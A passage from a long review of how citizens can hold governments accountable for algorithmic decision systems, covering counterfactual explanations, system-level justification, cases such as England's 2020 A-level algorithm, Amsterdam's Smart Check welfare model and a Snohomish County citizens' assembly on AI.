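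Secrecy is a harder problem, since people who know how a fraud model works may learn to evade it. Lazar answers that officials can explain such a system in private to elected representatives, as an army might explain its use of AI. That protects the model, but citizens must then rely on representatives who may belong to the same party as the minister.

### Advice that makes people dependent

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk (2025) asks what kind of explanation would give citizens power over a system. She examines two popular kinds and thinks each has a hidden drawback.

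A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have to change for the decision to go the other way. An immigration office might tell an applicant that she would have received a residence permit if she had had more money in the bank. Such explanations are easy to understand and do not require anyone to reveal the model. Defenders add that these explanations increase people's autonomy, because someone who knows how to reverse an unfavorable decision can make plans.

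Pamuk agrees that this gives people more power to get what they want, but argues that it also gives the state more power over them. Suppose a claimant's risk score is 0.23 and the agency checks everyone above 0.2. Either taking a job with fixed hours or moving out of a shared flat would bring her score below the threshold. The software reports only one of these options, and its designers decided which. She can't tell whether the advice suits her life, or why her working hours should matter. If she badly needs the money, she will probably follow the advice anyway.

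The danger is greater when more is at stake. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents how to keep their child. It might advise them to be punctual for appointments, stop drinking or move house, and few parents would dare to refuse. Such advice also implies that the parents are at fault and leaves the system's standards unquestioned. When people comply, their behaviour fits the model's patterns better, which makes the model more accurate and harder to reform.

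Human officials also tell people what to change. Pamuk replies that people can argue with an official, and that an official's advice is more likely to make sense to them. Her concern still seems too broad for some cases. A claimant who learns that a missing payslip caused the check gains something useful and loses very little. Advice becomes oppressive when it concerns parts of life with no obvious connection to the decision, and statistical models often find patterns there.

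### Transparency and its interpreters

The other popular remedy is to disclose as much as possible about the model. Few people can understand a complicated model directly, so computer scientists often build a simpler one that imitates it and shows which facts influenced a result. The agency might report that irregular hours added nine percentage points to the claimant's risk and a shared address added six.

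Pamuk points out that the simpler model is only an approximation, and that someone has to choose which features of the original it should represent closely. The disclosure also contains too much technical detail for most people to use, and too little explanation of what it means. Citizens therefore need experts to select, translate and simplify it. Government officials often need them too, and the experts may work for the company that sold the system. An audit for bias gives these experts even more influence, because they must decide what counts as bias.

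She accepts that transparency can reveal errors and is better than total secrecy, but she argues that it mostly helps people who are already experts, whom nobody elected and nobody can easily remove. Publishing a model that the public can't evaluate may also bring the government trust it has not earned.

### What officials should justify

Pamuk lists five things that officials could justify:

1. why a particular person received the decision they did
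2. why the algorithm, or decision rule, is appropriate
3. why the system optimises one metric and not another
4. how developers trained the algorithm to optimise that metric, and how well they succeeded
5. how the system affects society, including who gains, who loses and how it changes relations between people

Counterfactual advice and technical transparency deal mainly with the individual decision and the algorithm. Pamuk accepts that agencies can often satisfy existing law this way, much as Coglianese and Lehr argue. But the statistical links inside a model may make no sense even when everyone can see them. If a child-protection tool raises a family's score because of the parents' shopping habits, those habits may explain the score without giving anyone a reason to think it is appropriate.

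Pamuk therefore focuses on the choice of metric, the success of training and the effects on society. People chose the metric for a purpose, and they can defend that purpose in ordinary language even if nobody can explain why shopping habits predict neglect. She calls such a defence a "system-level justification" because it covers the whole decision system and its outcomes. The benefits agency would have to explain why it looks for overpayments rather than people who claim too little, why it regards a miss as four times as bad as a needless check, and which groups face most of the needless checks.

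Much of this would also satisfy Wong's publicity condition. Pamuk differs from Wong and Binns over which reasons count. Binns wants operators to justify their systems by reasons that all reasonable people could accept. Pamuk thinks this leaves citizens passive, because the standard is beyond political dispute. She would let a government appeal to the values of its own party, and citizens would then judge its justification through legislative hearings, public comments, protests, the press and elections.

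Pamuk's criticism of Binns is only partly fair. His account allows for sanctions, so citizens can do more than listen, but she is right that they have little say over the standard. Her own approach gives them more say but gives up some protection for minorities. A governing party could defend a model that burdens an unpopular minority by appealing to values that its voters really hold. Public reason would at least give the minority grounds to call that defence inadmissible.

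Pamuk also distinguishes her view from Lazar's, using a contrast drawn by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. An auditor checks a company's accounts against settled rules, whereas the company's owners can dismiss a manager who broke no rule but made bad choices. Pamuk thinks Lazar treats citizens too much like auditors. Machine-learned systems create new winners and losers, as a new budget does, so she wants citizens to judge them as they would judge a new policy. Her criticism understates how much the two views have in common. Lazar also wants officials to reveal the value judgements in a system so that citizens can object to them, and he wants citizens to be able to replace the people in power.

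A more serious difficulty is that citizens need experts to tell whether a system-level justification is true. An official can explain in plain language why a health programme should help the sickest patients, but Obermeyer and colleagues needed thousands of patient records to show that a model was failing to do so. Pamuk's approach gives citizens a clearer idea of what to ask experts, but citizens will still depend on those experts to learn how well training worked and whom the system harms.

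### Exam grades and child welfare

Pamuk's most successful example is the algorithm that produced A-level grades in England in 2020, after the pandemic led the government to cancel the exams that decide many university places. People had written its rules, so it was not machine learning, but it raised the same question about justification. According to Pamuk, it combined each school's past distribution of grades, teachers' ranking of their pupils, and past exam results in the subject. Roughly speaking, if one pupil in ten at a school had usually earned the top grade, about one in ten would get it again. Pupils in an unusually strong year group would therefore tend to get lower grades than they deserved.

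Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered the biggest reductions. Telling them how to get a better grade would have been useless, because the exams would never take place. Publishing the variables would have shown that school size mattered, but not whether this was a mistake. According to Pamuk, people could connect the harm to a choice because the government had explained that it aimed to limit grade inflation and keep the results close to those of earlier years. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned.

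Pamuk uses the case against Lazar. The algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and did not discriminate on any ground the law forbids, yet the public thought it unfair that state schools had lost out to private ones. Her causal claim is less secure, because students knew on results day that their grades were lower than they had expected and might have protested without hearing about grade inflation. The punishment was also imperfect, because only two officials resigned, even though the education secretary had authorised the algorithm and given instructions for it.

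The Allegheny Family Screening Tool had a very different history. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses this machine-learned model when someone reports concern about a child. It uses records from services such as mental health, housing, courts and jails to predict the risk of maltreatment. Call screeners consider the score alongside their own judgement when deciding whether to send an investigator.

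Pamuk calls the county's openness remarkable. The county published much of its data and methods, commissioned two outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch the screeners at work. Studies of the tool disagree. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and an evaluation commissioned by the county found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions, which they said had less effect only because screeners distrusted the tool. Another critic argued that the tool discriminates against poor families. Pamuk objects that this debate stayed among experts, and that county officials never defended their goals and trade-offs in a public forum that the affected families could easily reach.

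A public defence would have helped with the part of the dispute about values, such as how many needless investigations are justified to find one child in danger. But it would not have settled whether the tool changes the treatment of Black families, which is a question of fact.

The contrast with the exam grades is also less clear than it looks. A whole year group received the grades on the same day, and the students' families included many people whom politicians are used to hearing from. Child-welfare investigations happen to one family at a time, and parents who fear losing a child have good reason to stay quiet. They might not have protested even if the county had given an excellent justification.

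### The visa policy

Pamuk's third case concerns foreign students in the United States. Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) reported that the State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Unnamed senior officials said it would include AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, to find people who seemed to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The students did not see the evidence against them, and the government did not explain how it used AI.

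A counterfactual explanation might tell a student which phrases to delete, and so teach every other foreign student what not to write. Technical transparency might reveal that the model gave weight to verses from the Quran, without showing why. Pamuk would require the government to say how it defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts it used as training examples, whether it looked for supporters of every kind of terrorism, and how it weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a sympathiser.

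It is unclear how far AI was responsible for the revocations. At a trial in July 2025, immigration officials described a team of analysts who worked mainly from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of anti-Israel speech. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Landmark Trial Ends With Court's Ruling to Come* reports that the team wrote about 200 dossiers from a list of 5,000 names, and mentions no AI tool. One official admitted that he had passed every dossier he received to the State Department. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* describes another lawsuit, still in progress, in which trade unions allege that the government uses AI to monitor what visa holders write online. The uncertainty supports Pamuk's complaint, since the public still can't tell what the system consists of.

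Most of what the public knows came out through lawsuits. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* lists the dossiers, memos and "Catch and Revoke" guidance that the government disclosed for the trial and a court released in January 2026. Most of the resistance also came from courts. A Massachusetts judge found that officials had violated the students' right to free speech, and in August 2026 a California court ruled that the government may not revoke visas or deport people for protected speech. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* covers both rulings. But two appeals courts held that individual students had gone to the wrong court to challenge their detention, though a third let a similar challenge proceed. The administration also fired two immigration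 judges who had blocked deportations.

The case exposes a gap in any theory that makes officials answer chiefly to citizens, because foreign students can't vote. Axios reported that voters tended to dislike rallies critical of Israel, and quoted a White House adviser who said "it never hurts to be on the right side of an issue." A government in that position could justify its system openly and lose nothing at the next election. The students' best protection was a constitutional right that judges could enforce against the majority's wishes, which is closer to the auditor than to the owner. Pamuk wants political accountability to add to such rights, not replace them, but it may add very little for people outside the electorate.

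### Justification after the harm

The main objection to this position is that officials justify a system after it has done its damage, and can ignore criticism if nobody can punish them. A minister's later explanation does not restore the year lost by a student who has left the country. Pamuk concedes both points. She says that accountability always comes after the event, and that fully democratising these systems would also involve the public at the design stage. She also says there is "no guarantee" that system-level justifications will empower anyone. That requires an attentive and critical audience, effective ways to sanction officials, and a political culture in which holding them to account usually works.

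Those conditions are hard to meet, and public agencies are the easier case. In *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that a regulator keeps demanding changes from developers when it must itself answer to the public, often through the courts. American courts seldom help, because plaintiffs lack documents about the system, struggle to show that they have the right to sue, and cannot easily prove how the algorithm harmed them. A rejected job applicant may not even know that an algorithm was involved.

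Environmental law suggests a partial remedy. Before a large American building project goes ahead, opponents can sue for an accurate assessment of its effects and a hearing for the case against it. Metcalf and colleagues think that assessments of algorithms could work similarly if the public had a legal right to see and challenge them. A legislature could require the benefits agency to publish its system-level justification before the first check, and let claimants' groups sue if the justification left out the expected number of needless checks. Officials who knew they would have to defend a threshold of 0.2 in public might also choose it more carefully.

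An early justification would contain only predictions about whom the system will harm, so the agency would have to report again once it had results. A court could enforce the duty to publish, but it could not make the agency choose a different threshold merely because most claimants disliked the reasons for it. Claimants would have to persuade the minister or the legislature to change the threshold.

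## The view that some systems should be refused whatever the process

Some claimants object to the agency scoring them at all, wherever it sets the threshold. Most of the arguments so far are about who should choose a system's objective or defend it, on the assumption that there will be a system. By the time that debate starts, the agency may have signed a contract, spent much of its budget and set a launch date. Claimants can still ask for a different target, but it is probably too late to ask the agency not to use a model.

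There is also a moral reason to ask first whether to predict at all. A practice that wrongs someone is still wrong when other people approve of it. Suppose it is unjust to jail people for crimes they have not yet committed. Then using a model to pick whom to jail for such crimes would be unjust even if a citizens' assembly had chosen the best possible objective for the model.

### COMPAS without the disparity

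In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people to prevent future crimes. Critics of this "precrime" approach say that it fails to treat people as responsible agents, who might choose not to offend, and that it replaces rehabilitation with incapacitation. Narayanan does not commit himself to their view, but he argues that comparing error rates cannot settle the question, since a system might wrong every defendant equally.

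He thinks it is a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair, because one can learn little from a model's statistics about what happens to people, and the fairness of the whole decision process cannot be judged from the model. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties. Within any one county, the two groups benefited about equally. An audit of the score would have missed this difference between judges.

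Narayanan also uses the example of hiring software. Journalists found that one video-interview tool scored the same recording much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Such a tool could treat men and women alike and still score candidates almost at random. Narayanan suspects that employers buy these tools partly to avoid admitting that they do not know how to pick good staff. If so, the software is a bandage on a broken process, and the fairness audit is "a bandage for a bandage". He concedes that it is hard to test whether such audits delay deeper reform.

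The objection to precrime applies just as much to a judge who detains someone on a hunch, so it is an objection to preventive detention. But prediction by machine makes it easier to test whether detention prevents enough harm to justify the harm it causes. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. If people consider a month in jail half as bad as a robbery, for example, jailing someone for a month to prevent one robbery makes sense only if the robbery is at least 50% likely. Stevenson and Mayson found that people regard even short stays in jail as very harmful, and concluded that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to detain. Anyone who thinks a defendant's liberty should count for less than a victim's safety will dispute that conclusion.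 But the study shows that a public debate about these harms could end in a decision to refuse such systems.

Narayanan also raises a problem for anyone who wants the public to choose an objective. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials find out how they rank their values only by choosing between particular policies. People may not know how much worse it is to miss a wrong claim than to check someone needlessly, or they may change their minds when they learn that 180 people in every 1,000 would be checked needlessly. Narayanan would therefore combine goal-setting with building and testing models, so that people can see what each choice would do. That seems sensible, but the most informed debate would then happen when somebody has already built a model and wants to use it.

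### Seven objections to predicting people's futures

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, give more specific grounds for refusal in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They examine the use of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples, and studied eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS, the Allegheny child-welfare tool and the health-care model that predicted cost. They argue that the same seven objections apply to all eight.

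Choosing a better objective helps most with the complaint that developers predict a stand-in for what they care about, as with cost in the health-care model. But some goals have no good record to train on. Sales figures, for instance, don't show whether a salesperson helps colleagues.

Another objection is that good predictions can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a college has one place on a tutoring scheme. Anna has an 80% risk of dropping out because she plans to move to another city, and tutoring would reduce it to 78%. Ben has a 50% risk because he is failing mathematics, and tutoring would reduce it to 25%. A model trained to predict who drops out would choose Anna. The college should be estimating

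effect = P(drops out without tutoring) − P(drops out with tutoring)

which is 2 percentage points for Anna and 25 for Ben. This different objective answers the complaint in principle. But nobody can observe the same student both with and without tutoring, so the college would need an experiment or strong assumptions, and perhaps years of waiting. Narayanan recommends Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, for an overview of such methods. All four authors of *Against Predictive Optimization* also worked on that paper, so they evidently think that some of these systems can be repaired.

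People also change their behaviour to suit a model. One American proposal would have allocated donated kidneys by how many years of life each patient would gain from a transplant. It would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed when they were young, so people with kidney disease would have had less reason to look after themselves. The proposal failed partly for this reason. A new target can remove an incentive like this, but any target that affects people's lives will create others.

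The remaining objections are less about the objective. Developers often train a model on one population and use it on another. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts there detain too many people. Training on local data might fix this, but changing the objective would not.

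Wang and colleagues also doubt that anyone can predict individual lives accurately, partly because developers see so little of those lives and partly because people act on impulse. They cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. A simple formula using two facts about each defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. Their other main example is weaker because it concerns a biological process: sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The health-software company Epic advertised a model for predicting sepsis with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers measured 0.63. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition above one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5.) The gap shows that Epic oversold its product, but it is weak evidence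 about whether social outcomes are predictable.

The sixth objection is that no technical adjustment can remove unfairness between groups. Wang and colleagues, like Green, would look for remedies outside the model, such as helping defendants get to court instead of jailing those who might not appear.

Finally, people need a real chance to contest a decision. That requires explanations, access to their data and staff to hear appeals, which reduce the savings that made automation attractive. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials using a risk-profiling algorithm wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many had no effective way to correct the data. The government resigned in 2021. A right of appeal also may not win over the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised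 benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

Wang and colleagues conclude from these objections that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers must answer each objection before anyone uses the system. In the version published in 2024, they argue that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms" because it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its sellers promise.

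The evidence supports putting the burden of proof on developers, but not a ban. The researchers chose their eight cases for being consequential and well documented, and for more than half of the 56 combinations of case and objection they had only partial or circumstantial evidence. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do other serious harm. The benefits agency falls partly outside their definition because a claim is already right or wrong when the claimant submits it. An inspector can usually find out which, so doubts about predicting the future have less force there.

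### Consultation as cover

An agency that expects objections like these may consult the public, but critics warn that this can make matters worse. As Maas and Moreno Inglés recount, Sloane and colleagues (2022) denounced "participation-washing" and "exploitative and extractive forms of community involvement" in machine learning. Birhane and colleagues (2022) compared such involvement to the way colonial rulers drew local authorities into their government, which made an unfair order look as if people had accepted it.

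The first complaint is that the consultation lends legitimacy to a project whose existence was never up for discussion. The second is that it takes work from people who get little in return. For example, claimants might spend their evenings reading documents and pointing out faults, and their work would improve the fraud model that the agency would use on them.

The clearest sign of participation-washing is that the people consulted can't stop the project. Maas and Moreno Inglés, citing research by Delgado and colleagues, note that refusal is often not an option. Another sign is a meeting held after the agency has hired a contractor, since it is unlikely to be about whether to hire one. It is also suspicious if the organisers adopt every suggestion that improves the system but ignore every objection to having it, or if they later cite the meetings as support without mentioning that the participants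 were opposed. Unpaid work is easier to spot, by asking who was paid and who gained. A consultation limited to details can still be honest if the organisers say that they have already made the main decision.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model is a good test of this view because the city did far more than most to build it responsibly. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Caseworkers had screened applications for social assistance and sent doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. From 2019, the city developed a model to do the first screening instead, hoping to investigate fewer people and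 find more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports found that the model sent anyone with a score above 0.56 for investigation. Officials had judged that over half the applications in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective, so the model was learning officials' opinions as well as applicants' errors.

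The city measured fairness by the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first model failed this test, wrongly flagging 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The developers then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others in the average loss. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and they did the reverse among applications that had not. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

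| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about the model in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, it wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The city removed age and some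 other variables in response, but continued the project. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model could judge applications better than staff could. It then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and were hardly any more likely to find a problem. The city, however, reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, though the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' version is easier to check because it published its figures. But it notes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so neither side could compare the two methods on the same applications. Raising the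 threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

The alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing.

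The city dropped the model because it might not treat all groups alike. The Participation Council had asked for it to be refused for a different reason. It thought it wrong to profile every applicant in search of a few irregularities, even with a model that was free of bias. If the pilot had found no bias and fewer needless investigations, Smart Check would probably have gone ahead over the council's objection, as in Narayanan's imaginary version of COMPAS.

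The case therefore shows the main sign of participation-washing, because the people consulted could change the variables but could not stop the project. Openresearch.amsterdam says that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing the algorithm. That description is generous, but the same page does report that the council wanted the project stopped. The charge of unpaid work fits less well, because Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the municipality, refers to a monthly allowance for members. The same document records that the council was abolished in January 2024 after an evaluation found that it was not working properly, and does not link the abolition to Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor, whose advice the city must consider but need not follow.

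### What refusal leaves in place

When Amsterdam gave up the model, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that this was "a bit like no decision". Caseworkers also have objectives, such as clearing a backlog or avoiding blame, but these are unwritten, so journalists can't request a copy. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

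Refusal could do considerable harm in some settings. Narayanan cites a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who simulated replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's predictions. They estimated that courts could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime, or reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number. These results come from simulations and don't settle how many people courts should jail, but refusing every such model may keep some defendants in jail needlessly.

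A refused system can be replaced with something other than the old process. Wang and colleagues suggest simple published categories, or partial lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, though they doubt that lotteries suit decisions such as bail. The benefits agency could check claims at random, which would treat everyone alike and involve no profiling. Among the 1,000 claimants described earlier, 100 random checks would find about 16 wrong claims and disturb 84 people needlessly. The model would find 60 and disturb 40. Claimants may disagree about whether avoiding profiling is worth 44 more needless checks. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam to stop, suggested using an algorithm instead to find people who are entitled to assistance but never apply.

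An open process can allow for refusal. Bachmann and colleagues, for example, propose a separate decision on whether to authorise each use. Amsterdam could have asked the Participation Council in 2021 whether to build Smart Check, and agreed in advance what would happen if it said no. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the Participation Council would ever have approved it. If he is right, giving that council the final say would have amounted to a ban by a body that did not represent everyone who pays for assistance or might one day need it. The elected council could have made the decision after hearing from recipients, if officials had told it about the project in time.

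Some systems would violate somebody's rights even if everyone else approved. People disagree about which systems these are, so a legislature or a court has to decide. The EU's AI Act, for example, forbids using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. Elected politicians wrote that prohibition through an ordinary legislative process, and it now binds agencies no matter how well they consult.

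## Whether non-experts can judge these choices, and in what settings

Members of Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to profiling every applicant without knowing how the city reweighted its training data. People seem to need more knowledge to choose a threshold or a fairness measure. Kasy thinks they can still make these choices, because they can understand the decision problem even when they cannot understand the model. For example, anyone can see that an agency that checks more claims will catch more errors and disturb more people who did nothing wrong. Sceptics doubt that lay people can weigh statistical trade-offs. One reason, given in *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), is that people would have to work out each group's percentages in their heads to treat groups fairly. The paper cites research that even college-level laypeople cannot do this.

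Both sides could be right, because they have different tasks in mind. Someone may be unable to apply a fairness formula and still have a sound view on whether finding 60 more wrong claims justifies 140 more needless checks. Most experiments so far have tested whether people can apply the formula.

### Following a formula

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard about a program that suggests vacancies to candidates. The dashboard rated each group of invented candidates on four fairness measures and combined the ratings into one overall score. After a tutorial, participants spent about 17 minutes on tasks, and 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that the program treated worst. Of the other 28, half gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and only four named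 the wrong group. Yet the median score on a test of understanding was only 43% after the tasks, compared with 40% before. Participants who took longer over the task were better at finding the worst-treated group, but those who did well on the test were not.

The 43% is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it looks, because almost three quarters of the marks involved the dashboard's own overall score and only 16% explicitly tested what the four measures mean. The dashboard also showed at a glance which groups scored worst, which makes the success of the 42 less impressive. Verheyden and colleagues accept this, and warn that people may need more understanding to trade one measure against another or to justify a choice.

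The human-resources staff did no better than the job seekers, despite their professional experience of hiring. Participants who already knew something about fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard, but scored little better than anyone else.

The researchers worry that confident but mistaken people could mislead a group discussion. Their example is someone who thinks a high "impact ratio" means an algorithm is fair, when, they say, it means the opposite. But they define the ratio as a group's rate of suggestions divided by the rate for the most privileged group, so a high ratio should mean nearly equal treatment. If this is a slip, it shows that even specialists can get these measures backwards.

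Older surveys also found low scores. For *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), Saha, Schumann and colleagues first asked 147 people in the United States nine questions about a simple rule, such as that women's share of job offers should equal their share of applicants. The average score was 6.2 out of nine, but seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have got about half of those right. In a second survey, 349 people each saw one of four rules about hiring. They averaged 53%, after the researchers dropped questions that did not measure understanding reliably. People with a bachelor's degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school. The hardest rule required employers to turn down equal shares of qualified men and qualified women, and people who saw it scored about 11 points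 lower than those who saw the simplest rule.

In the first survey, 57 participants said they had relied wholly or partly on their own ideas of the right decision instead of just following the rule. They averaged less than 5, compared with 7.1 for those who used only the rule. Saha and colleagues think they did this because they did not understand the rule, which is plausible, since they were also worse at explaining it. But several people who saw the hardest rule wrote that they did not understand why an employer would reject qualified candidates at all. This may have lowered their scores, but it is a reasonable question about the consequences of a hiring policy, and someone would have to answer it at a public meeting.

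Verheyden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the views of participants who understand the measures better. The findings about education are a strong reason not to, because better-educated people would gain influence at the expense of people who, as Saha and colleagues point out, are likely to bear more of the harm from biased systems. Weighting could also change the outcome, because people who understood a rule better were slightly more likely to dislike it. A short quiz is a good way for organisers to find out what they need to explain again, but requiring people to pass one before they have a say would be too much like a literacy test for voters.

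### Judging a consequence

Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, came closer to testing judgement. They interviewed eight social-work students and four parents for about 90 minutes each, using synthetic cases based on child-welfare records from Allegheny County. Participants looked at pairs of children and said whether the system should treat them alike. They also considered three fairness rules, which the researchers explained with pictures. Eight of the 12 wanted error rates to be equal across groups. Support was lower for flagging the same share of each group as high risk (43% of answers, averaged over five attributes such as age and race) and for leaving the attribute out of the model (42%).

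The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages. Only two people wanted the model to ignore a child's age, and many of the others pointed out that a child who cannot yet talk is at greater risk. They split evenly on whether the model should use race. One parent feared that a model that knew a family's race would lead to systemic racism, while one student thought it needed to know in order to counteract bias. Specialists disagree along similar lines. The parent's view rests partly on the factual assumption that leaving race out keeps bias out, and an expert could have explained that other records often reveal a family's race.

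Some participants also wanted rules that conflict. Eight wanted equal error rates and six wanted equal shares of high-risk predictions across races, so at least two of the 12 must have wanted both. In general, a useful model cannot satisfy both rules if the true level of risk differs between the groups. But people often want incompatible things until they see the available options, and many of these participants said they would accept unequal accuracy between groups rather than make the system less accurate overall. Wanting both rules therefore need not show a failure of understanding. The study shows that people without technical training can give reasons a designer could use, though 12 participants, mostly students, can't show what most parents think.

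*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a newer survey, had more participants but asked them less. They chose between levels of bias and levels of privacy risk. In a scenario about prison, 48 of 99 chose no bias and a high chance that someone could work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Another 21 chose high bias and no such risk. This is a clear preference, but the intermediate options were "slight" and "moderate", which people will interpret differently. The survey by Stevenson and Mayson described earlier avoided much of this problem by asking people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime.

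### The benefit check without a formula

The benefits agency could ask about its threshold in a similar way. It would first explain how long a check takes, which documents people must produce and whether their payments stop. It would then explain what happens when nobody notices an overpayment, including any debt that builds up. Finally, it would say that about 155 of every 1,000 claims are wrong, and show what would happen under each option.

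| What the agency does | People checked who did nothing wrong | Wrong claims missed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks nobody | 0 | 155 |
| Checks the 100 people at highest risk | 40 | 95 |
| Checks the 300 people at highest risk | 180 | 35 |
| Checks everybody | 845 | 0 |

Specialists usually present such counts in a "confusion matrix", a table of a model's right and wrong predictions. Shen, Jin and colleagues, in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, redesigned this table for people without technical training. The version above shows only the two kinds of mistake, because the argument is about those.

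The agency can then ask participants about one step at a time. Would they check another 140 people who have done nothing wrong to find 60 more wrong claims? If so, would they check a further 665 to find the last 35? Somebody who answers yes and then no has in effect judged that missing a wrong claim is between 2⅓ and 19 times as bad as checking someone who has done nothing wrong. Participants never have to see this ratio, because the agency's statisticians can work it out from the answers. The agency would still need a way to combine many people's answers.

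The agency should also ask people for their reasons. One person may choose to check nobody because being under suspicion is so distressing, and another because they object to risk scores. The second person might accept the random checks described earlier, so the agency should offer those as an option too.

The judgement is still hard in this format, because people must imagine being checked, or owing money they cannot repay, and must trust that the counts are right. Adding the same counts for each group of claimants would make the table longer, but without them nobody could tell which group would face most of the needless checks.

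### The assembly in Snohomish County

A citizens' assembly is a mini-public of the kind Lin discusses, in which randomly selected members end by making recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* says that governments have used them more than 600 times. In May and June 2026, Snohomish County, Washington, which has over 870,000 residents, held one on its own use of AI. News stories had revealed that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT for tasks such as writing speeches and drafting policy, and county council members wanted to know what residents expected.

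The organiser, Civic Genius, part of the non-profit National Civic League, posted 15,000 letters. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people who might have no permanent address, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. It drew a sample of 40 people that reflected the county's mix of age, gender, race, ethnicity and place of residence. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* therefore gives the number of participants as 40, but 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final vote. Participants received $500 each for about 40 hours, and the organisers provided childcare.

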